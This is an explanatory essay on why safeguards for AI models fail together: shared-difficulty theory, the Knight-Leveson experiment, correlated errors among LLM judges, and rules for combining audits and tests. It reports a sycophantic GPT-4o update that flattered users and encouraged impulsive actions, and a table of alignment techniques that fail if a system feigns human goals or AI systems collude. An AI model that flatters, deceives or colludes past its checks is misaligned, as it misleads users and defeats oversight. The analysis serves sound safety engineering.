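Safeguards that tend to miss the same defects protect less well together than independent ones would. Suppose a system has 100 defects, 80 easy to find and 20 hard. An audit misses 4 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones. If validation has the same miss rates for easy and hard defects, it misses 13 of the remaining 20. It would catch 80% of all 100 defects, but it catches only 35% of those the audit missed. Ten such safeguards would together miss more defects than three independent ones that each catch 80%.

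The product rule can be much further off when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times as often as the product rule predicts.

Some defects may have a difficulty of 1, as the asthma error did for ordinary data audits and held-out tests. If one defect in ten is like this, the joint miss rate stays above 10% no matter how many such checks an organisation adds.

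A hospital can't use the theorem to calculate its joint miss rate, because nobody knows how hard a real model's defects are to detect. But anyone who multiplies miss rates has to justify assuming that all defects are equally hard to detect, which is rarely plausible.

### Safeguards that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw on the same methods and so struggle with the same cases. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If methods A and B have separate difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the joint miss rate is:

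E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same defects are hard for both methods, but negative if defects that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In that case the pair does better than independent safeguards. Suppose the audit is as before, but validation uses quite different evidence:

| Defects | Share of all defects | Audit misses | Validation misses | Both miss |
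|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the audit | 20% | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Easy for the audit | 80% | 5% | 23.75% | 1.2% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 20% | 1.75% |

Each safeguard still misses 20% on average, but the pair misses 1.75%, compared with 13% for two safeguards that struggle with the same defects.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of experimental programs and found one positive value and one negative value, the latter from a rather contrived comparison. Still, a positive covariance can be smaller than the variance, so combining different methods should usually work better than combining similar ones if the methods are equally good.

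Safeguards are often not equally good. Suppose one audit misses 20% of defects, and the choice is between adding a second audit and adding a crude check that misses 40% of all defects, hard or easy. The crude check misses twice as many defects by itself, but combining it with the first audit gives a joint miss rate of 8% (40% of 20%), compared with 13% for two audits. If the crude check missed 70% of defects, the joint rate would be 14%, and the second audit would be the better choice. These figures also assume that one alarm is enough to start an investigation. Littlewood and colleagues note that if two out of three safeguards have to agree, mixing methods can make things worse.

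### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

According to the theory, independent work does not guarantee independent failures. The best-known test of this concerned N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily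 tested program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently, their separate failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. The shared faults also appeared at both universities, so the students had not learned them from a common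 teacher. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected that the programs were too small and too lightly tested. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

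In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in earlier UCLA work that reported failure rates. The newer UCLA experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so the count does not show whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also tested 20 other programs and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

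Knight and Leveson make the stronger case, but they rejected for only one problem the assumption that programs fail independently, and they did not claim that several programs are no better than one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three programs voting by majority were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular combination.

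Interest in N-version programming has returned because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Whether the extra versions improve reliability depends partly on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Language models that check one another

Organisations often use one language model to grade or monitor another. This check is of little use if both models make the same errors, and there is now considerable evidence that they often do.

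In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also distort grading, because a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. It therefore overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

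Using a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

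effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, well short of the near certainty one might expect from such agreement. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

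People disagree about many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But this disagreement explained only about 7% of the shortfall from independent voting. The models seem to err on the same items for reasons mostly unrelated to human disagreement, so people may be poor at predicting where a panel will fail. The nine judge models are now old, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect more accurate models to make more independent errors.

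A common remedy for shared errors is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models of widely varying size, using probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

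The formula for two safeguards shows why the benefit is so small. If each checker misses 20%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both miss rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers, but the probes produced fewer joint errors (9.1% against 13.3%) because they were more accurate. The models in this study judged a fixed list of claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

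*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading, reluctance to give top marks and unwritten conventions, but the data could not separate them.

### Seven alignment techniques and their common weaknesses

Without enough failures to count, researchers can still ask under which conditions each safeguard would fail. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques that aim to make highly capable AI systems safe:

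- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses ratings from another AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty and alters them.
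- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

They judged each technique against seven conditions that might make it fail.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the technique's cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
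| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Early in training, a system starts pretending to share human goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
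| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Using all three would therefore add much less safety than using three techniques with separate weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. They also argue that a somewhat less reliable technique can deserve priority if it fails under different conditions from the rest, for the same reason that the crude check could be more useful than a second audit.

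The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The entries also don't show how likely a condition is or how often a technique would fail under it, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from the table. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that could affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely to appear and leaves out weaknesses specific to one technique.

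They also left out safety evaluations and monitoring, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the seven techniques. Their method can be applied to audits, validation, explanations and monitoring, but their results do not carry over, because these four safeguards check a system while the seven techniques mostly shape one.

### What the four safeguards can have in common

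Different safeguards often use the same data. A random hold-out comes from the records that the data auditor inspected, and reviewers usually run explanations on the same test cases. If none of the images in that data has a hospital tag, neither the test score nor the heatmaps will show what the model does with one. Monitoring uses new data, but a drift measure such as the population stability index compares it with the training data, so it doesn't flag a defect that was there from the start.

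Safeguards that use separate data can still fail together if they rely on the same wrong label. For the health-cost algorithm, a hold-out test, a comparison of error rates by race and a monthly accuracy chart would all have compared its scores with patients' costs, so their results would have agreed even though cost was the wrong label. The same problem affects attempts to measure shared errors. Researchers often compare a panel of AI judges with a reference set of answers they assume is sound. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the reference set share the judges' biases, the result is "silently wrong".

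A team that runs several safeguards brings the same misunderstandings to each. If the developers believe that an input is available at admission when it really arrives hours later, they will probably repeat the error in the documents, design the tests around it and see nothing odd when the input tops a list of important features. A separate team may question the belief, but it may also share it, since the students in Virginia and California made the same mistakes independently. Separation can also weaken other defences. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 aircraft because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements.

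Teams can also make their safeguards more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in software that uses several versions of the same program. Debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. Something similar could happen if a hospital tunes its validation tests and its monitoring alerts on the same list of past incidents. Both would get better at catching those incidents, but the remaining defects would tend to be ones that both miss.

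Safeguards that use different data, labels and teams can still fail together if nobody asks the right question. For the sepsis model, the question was whether the score rose before or after the doctor acted. Until 2024, no published validation had measured the model's performance before treatment began, and larger samples from more hospitals could not answer the question without that measurement.

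## Designing a combination and deciding when safeguards disagree

Choosing safeguards works better when a team starts from the harms a model could cause and picks safeguards for each one. Many teams instead choose by habit. They rerun the tests they used for the last model, add a dashboard, and end up with several checks for the same problem.

### From harms to safeguards

The design takes six steps:

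1. List the hazards, meaning the ways the model could harm someone. The people who will use it often know of hazards that the developers have not considered.
2. Trace each hazard to the defects that could cause it. A missed cancer could come from wrong labels, a shortcut or a new camera.
3. Assign at least two unlike safeguards to each defect. They should differ in their data, labels or methods, because similar safeguards tend to miss the same defects.
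4. Set a threshold for each safeguard before anyone sees its results.
5. Name a person who can stop the release and a person who can switch the model off later.
6. Use every finding, including failures after release, to update the list of hazards and defects.

People who have spent a year on a model can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. Setting thresholds early makes this harder, because the team has already written down what it would reject.

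Naming someone who can stop the release is also difficult. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that can change a model. According to the Federal Reserve, the critics need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A junior validator may have the first two but lack the standing to delay a launch.

### A worked example: ink marks beside moles

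Suppose a group of clinics wants a model that scores photos of moles taken by family doctors and flags the moles that a dermatologist should see within two weeks. The developers trained it on photos from dermatology clinics. The table shows part of the plan, with invented figures.

| Hazard | Possible defect | Unlike safeguards | Limit set in advance | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
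| A patient with melanoma waits months | The model relies on ink that dermatologists draw around suspicious moles | Explanation: heatmaps. Validation: the same photos with the ink edited out | Removing the ink raises the miss rate by at most 5 points | Head of dermatology |
| A patient with dark skin and melanoma waits months | Too few such photos in the training data | Data audit: a count by skin tone. Validation: a separate miss rate | At most 3 misses in 60 melanomas on dark skin | Head of dermatology |
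| Harmless moles fill the urgent clinic | A new phone camera changes the scores | Validation: photos from several phones. Monitoring: the weekly share flagged | Between 8% and 16% flagged each week | Clinic manager |

A reviewer finds that 11 of 40 heatmaps highlight ink. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since heatmaps can also highlight a mark that a model ignores. The validators therefore test the model on 200 photos of melanomas with ink beside them, and it misses 20 (10%). When they edit out the ink, it misses 70 (35%). As a control, they instead edit out patches of plain skin of the same size, and it misses 22. The editing itself therefore has little effect, and the model relies on the ink. The 25-point increase is far above the limit, so the head of dermatology stops the release.

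The developers retrain the model on photos without ink and test it on 200 new melanoma photos. It misses 24 with the ink and 28 without it, which is within the limit. Its miss rate on photos with ink has risen from 10% to 12%. The old model had gained from the shortcut, so someone who looked only at the standard test might conclude that the repair had made the model worse.

After release, staff monitor how many photos contain ink and how often the model flags photos with and without it. If family doctors start to circle moles that worry them, the model will flag a higher share of the circled moles even if it ignores ink, because those moles are more suspicious. Staff can check whether the ink itself affects the model by repeating the editing test on a sample of live photos. The team also adds ink to the items counted in the next data audit and repeats the editing test whenever it retrains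 the model.

Safeguards can also inform one another in a different order. A complaint after release may lead to a targeted test, and the result may lead an auditor to re-examine the labels.

### The cost of letting any safeguard stop a release

Safeguards that examine different things will sometimes disagree, so a team needs a rule for deciding whether to release the model when they do. The most cautious rule is a veto, under which one alarm stops the release. If each of four safeguards wrongly flags 5% of sound models, and their false alarms are independent, all four will pass about 81.5% of sound models (0.95⁴), and the veto will stop the other 18.5%.

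Requiring several safeguards to agree reduces false alarms but lets more defective models through. How many more depends on how many safeguards can detect the defect. In the table, each safeguard has an 80% chance of catching a widely visible defect, independently of the others. Only one safeguard can catch a narrowly visible defect, also with an 80% chance, and the other three flag the model only by accident. In the last row, any alarm pauses the release, and a follow-up test decides whether it goes ahead. The test clears 90% of false alarms and confirms 95% of real ones.

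| Rule | Sound models stopped | Models with a widely visible defect released | Models with a narrowly visible defect released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm stops the release | 18.5% | 0.2% | 17% |
| Two alarms stop it | 1.4% | 2.7% | 88% |
| Three alarms (a majority) stop it | 0.05% | 18% | 99% |
| Any one alarm pauses it, and a follow-up decides | 2.0% | 0.3% | 24% |

Majority voting is a poor rule for combining different kinds of safeguards, because a team chooses them to detect problems that the others miss. When only one safeguard detects a problem, the majority overrules it. In the mole example, the standard test and the data audit could both have passed the model that relied on ink. Majority voting is better suited to a panel whose members all look at the same evidence.

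The veto does much better on narrowly visible defects. But if one candidate model in twenty has such a defect, about four out of five of the models that the veto stops are sound, and managers who notice this may start to overrule it. A pause with a follow-up test keeps most of the protection and stops about a tenth as many sound models. It still delays 18.5% of sound models, so the team needs staff and fresh test data ready for the follow-up.

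The 5% false alarm rate has to cover all of a safeguard's checks together. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of patient groups tested, as it does with the number of months of monitoring. If a validation report tests 20 groups separately at 5% each, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. When safeguards tend to raise false alarms together, for example because two of them use the same faulty batch of photos, they stop fewer sound models than the table suggests.

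### Giving safeguards different weights

A weighted rule accounts for each safeguard's reliability. It starts with the odds that a candidate model has a serious defect and multiplies them by a factor for each safeguard's result. If the safeguard raises an alarm, the factor is the share of defective models it flags divided by the share of sound models it flags. If the model passes, the factor is the share of defective models that pass divided by the share of sound models that pass.

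Suppose one candidate model in ten has a serious defect, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Validation flags 80% of defective models and 5% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 16 and a pass multiplies them by 0.21. A review of explanations flags 50% of defective models and 25% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 2 and a pass by 0.67.

| Validation | Review of explanations | Chance of a serious defect |
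|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 1.5% |
| Pass | Alarm | 4.5% |
| Alarm | Pass | 54% |
| Alarm | Alarm | 78% |

Whether a 4.5% chance of a defect is too high depends on the relative damage from the two possible mistakes. If releasing a defective model does 20 times as much damage as delaying a sound one, the team should stop any release with a chance of a defect above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The model with only an alarm from the explanations would just pass. If the damage is 50 times as great, the limit falls to about 2% and the team should delay the same model.

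This calculation uses evidence better than a vote does, but few teams know the rates that go into it. It also assumes that the two safeguards err independently. More seriously, a pass is reassuring only about defects that the safeguard could have caught. If the explanations suggest a shortcut that works just as well in the test cases, passing the test is no evidence against it. The factor for the pass should then be 1 instead of 0.21, and the chance of a defect is 18% instead of 4.5%. A team that skips this correction will dismiss justified worries because of irrelevant tests.

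### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had doubts about it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release it in unusual detail.

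The company trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rates the model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. This update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

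Before the release, the company had four kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored prompts | Generally good | Hardly; none of the tests required for release tracked it |
| Safety tests | No reported obstacle to release | Hardly; those that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Users seemed to like it | Hardly; it measured approval and usage |
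| Experts who tried the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off | Yes, but nobody had asked them to look for it |

The new reward signal used in training came from users' approval, and the A/B test counted the same kind of approval as success. If training taught a model to please users, that defect would therefore help it do well on the test.

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and it chose the test results. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the next two days staff watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous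 version, which took about 24 hours.

Under a majority rule, the company would have released the update, because three of the four checks found no problem. Weighting the evidence would also have favoured release if the company had treated the A/B test as a good sign about everything, which is roughly what it did. Giving the expert testers a veto would have stopped the release. A pause for a follow-up test might also have stopped it, if someone had turned the vague complaint about tone into something measurable. For example, staff could have given the old and new versions the same prompts from users with bad plans and compared how often each version agreed. OpenAI researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work.

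The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not say how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy about half of those updates, a strict veto would have blocked half of them, while pausing for a few days of targeted tests would still have been practical.

A week after the rollout began, OpenAI announced several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch. The company committed to acting on testers' impressions and indirect measurements even when A/B tests look good.
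- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The commitment to block launches nearly gives expert testers a veto, although managers still decide which impressions are serious enough to block one. The announcement could not show how well the company would keep these promises when a tester's unease delayed an important launch.

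Monitoring caught the defect quickly here because the defect was conspicuous and a huge number of people used the model, but only after the update had reached them. A slower harm, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, would probably not have been clear after two days.

### Bank guidance in the United States

Regulators have written parts of this process into official documents. SR 26-2, the US bank guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, but regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or takes unsafe risks with its models.

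SR 26-2 ties the amount of checking to a model's materiality, which depends on how much the bank's decisions rely on the model and what the model is used for. A bank may do little more than list an immaterial model and watch whether its use grows. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests telling users about its limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is a sensible way to handle a missing safeguard, but monitoring can replace validation only for defects that show up quickly in use.

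Under the guidance, banks should also consider risk across all their models, including shared data, assumptions and methods that could make several models fail at once. The guidance does not apply this reasoning to the checks on a single model, where relying on shared data can do just as much harm.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank has to use its general risk policies to decide how to check such systems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of these technologies.

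### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, examine the training data for bias, and test the system against thresholds set in advance. They will also have to build in logging and human oversight, and monitor the system after sale. These requirements cover most of the six design steps. Makers will have to correct or withdraw a system that does not comply.

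These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes came into force on 27 July and postponed them:

| High-risk systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

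The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed compliance standards. Without those standards, companies know they must test for accuracy but have little official guidance on how much is enough. The amendment also widens the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help auditors who could not compare groups because nobody was willing to collect the data.

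### Plans for changing medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most explicit rule for what happens after a failed test. A manufacturer normally needs new permission to change an AI device significantly, which discourages it from retraining a model that has started to drift. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

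A plan has three parts: a list of specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The December 2024 text of the guidance recommends that the protocol cover the following:

- How the manufacturer will collect new data and keep test cases separate from training cases. The test cases should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data.
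- What triggers retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data.
- Which measures the new version must meet, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
- How the manufacturer will inform users and monitor the device after the update.

If a new version fails the validation criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not release the change. The FDA allows another test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This condition matters because repeated attempts make almost any test easier to pass. An update with a 20% chance of passing a test has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts.

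The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose a plan accepts any version that is at most three points less sensitive than the one before. Five updates that each lose two points would all pass, but the device would end up ten points less sensitive than the one the FDA reviewed. Comparing each version with the original would reveal this decline.

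*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that followed such a plan. The update was to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) as the original, and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

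Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans, which FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) stresses are optional. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, or 5.4%. Public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements that the researchers looked for, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. Manufacturers may avoid the plans because they have to predict their changes precisely enough to write tests for them, which is difficult for a new product.

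Generative AI makes the same difficulty more severe because one device may answer an almost unlimited range of questions. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate and monitor such devices. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper has received more than 500 comments, and their advice differs widely.

### Can more safeguards make a system less safe?

Official frameworks mostly add checks, and some researchers argue that this can backfire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US experts called for more guards at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the danger. He described three ways this could happen, which also apply to safeguards for models:

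- A new component can bring down the whole system. A fire in one engine can destroy an aircraft even if the other engines work, so adding engines increases this risk. Similarly, monitoring software with access to live patient records can leak them or crash the system it is watching.
- People make less effort when they know that others will check the same thing. Sagan called this social shirking.
- People take more risks because they feel protected. A hospital might accept a weaker model because a doctor will review its scores, although the doctor may be relying on the hospital's tests.

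Norman (2004) gives an example of possible shirking in *With safety and security, more can be less*. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but one case cannot show whether fewer would have noticed the error. He adds a fourth problem, which is that dedicated workers get around safeguards that obstruct their work, for example by propping open a locked door. Staff who silence a stream of false alerts, as with the sepsis model, do much the same.

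The main reply to Sagan is that these effects exist but may be too small to outweigh the benefits of adding guards. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that the result depends heavily on how much shirking is assumed. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value with each added guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their successes are otherwise independent.

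| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

With Sagan's numbers, a third guard is slightly harmful and a sixth makes the whole force useless, but with the mildest version, ten guards are better than six. Bunn considers a percentage reduction more plausible, since many facilities have large guard forces that their managers evidently do not believe are useless. He adds that larger teams can make each member more effective, for example by allowing a rule that two people must be present for any critical task. But hiring in a hurry can lower standards, and some guards at US nuclear plants reported that this had happened after 2001.

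Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. A computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) partly supported Sagan. In the simulation, disloyal guards could make a growing force less effective, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a failure by itself but left the system more exposed to one. These results depend on the model's assumptions too. In an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan kept the capacity to supervise guards constant while their number grew, so supervision was bound to get worse. In practice, an organisation with many safeguards needs someone with time to supervise the checks as well as the model.

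People are probably less likely to shirk when each safeguard checks something different. Ten people reviewing the same report can each assume that the others will read it carefully, but the only person comparing the label with patients' health can't rely on anyone else to do it. Checks that fall between two people's jobs may still be missed. For example, a validator and a data auditor may each assume that the other has looked for leaks. Assigning each check to a named person reduces that risk and takes almost no effort.

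Under the veto rule, a fifth safeguard with a 5% false alarm rate raises the share of sound models stopped from 18.5% to 22.6%. If it catches nothing that the other four miss, the extra delays add no protection and give staff another reason to ignore alarms. Bunn's remedy for the dispute over guards was to collect data from mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force. An organisation can similarly plant defects in a model and compare how many its reviewers find with and without the extra safeguard.

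## Measuring coverage and finding gaps

Coverage is the share of relevant defects that at least one safeguard would catch in time to act. Nobody can measure it exactly without a complete list of defects, but a team can estimate parts of it by planting defects, comparing what separate reviewers find, and studying past failures.

### A table of defects and safeguards

A team can start by listing the kinds of defect it knows about and marking which safeguards could reveal each one. The table does this for the model that flags photos of moles for a dermatologist, using invented entries. "Yes" means the safeguard, as the clinics actually run it, could reveal the defect.

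| Defect | Data audit | Validation | Explanation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical errors label some melanomas harmless | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The model relies on ink marks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Too few photos of dark skin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A new phone camera changes the scores | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Melanomas that nobody biopsied count as harmless | No | No | No | No |

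None of the safeguards catches the problem in the last row. The developers counted a mole as harmless unless a biopsy found cancer, so an auditor who compares the labels with the biopsy reports will find nothing wrong. Validation and monitoring use the same labels, so they miss the problem too. The clinics could close this gap by checking a cancer registry two years later for patients who never had a biopsy.

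A safeguard marked "yes" can still miss the defect often, so the next step is to replace the answers with estimated miss rates. The last two columns show how often all four safeguards would miss the defect, first if their misses were independent, and then if their misses overlapped so much that the other three caught nothing the best one missed.

| Defect | Data audit | Validation | Explanation | Monitoring | All miss it (independent) | All miss it (full overlap) |
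|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical errors | 40% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 40% |
| Ink marks | 90% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 9% | 20% |
| Dark skin | 10% | 30% | 100% | 80% | 2% | 10% |
| New phone camera | 100% | 60% | 100% | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| No biopsy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two safeguards are marked "yes" for clerical errors, but together they would still miss more than a third of those errors. If the five defects are equally likely, coverage is 68% when the safeguards miss defects independently and 62% when their misses overlap fully. Deleting the last row would raise the 68% to 85% without making any patient safer, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the list of defects used to calculate it.

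A table with a yes in every row can also mislead. In 2019 a hospital could have drawn up a table for the sepsis model and entered a yes under validation in a row called "relies on the wrong signals", even though validation with the usual cut-off could not reveal that the model relied on treatment orders. A row is useful only if it describes the defect precisely enough for someone to name the test that would reveal it.

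### Planting defects and counting the catches

The miss rates in such a table are guesses until someone measures them. One way to do this is to plant flaws, called seeded defects, and count how many the reviewers find. Someone outside the review team copies the model or its data and, for example, swaps some labels, adds a tag to the images of one class or puts test patients into the training set. The reviewers get their usual time and tools but do not know which flaws were planted or how many. Some copies should have no planted flaws, so that the exercise also measures false alarms.

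Small exercises leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if the reviewers find all 20 planted defects, their miss rate could be about 14%, by the same formula that gives the 3/n bound for validation tests.

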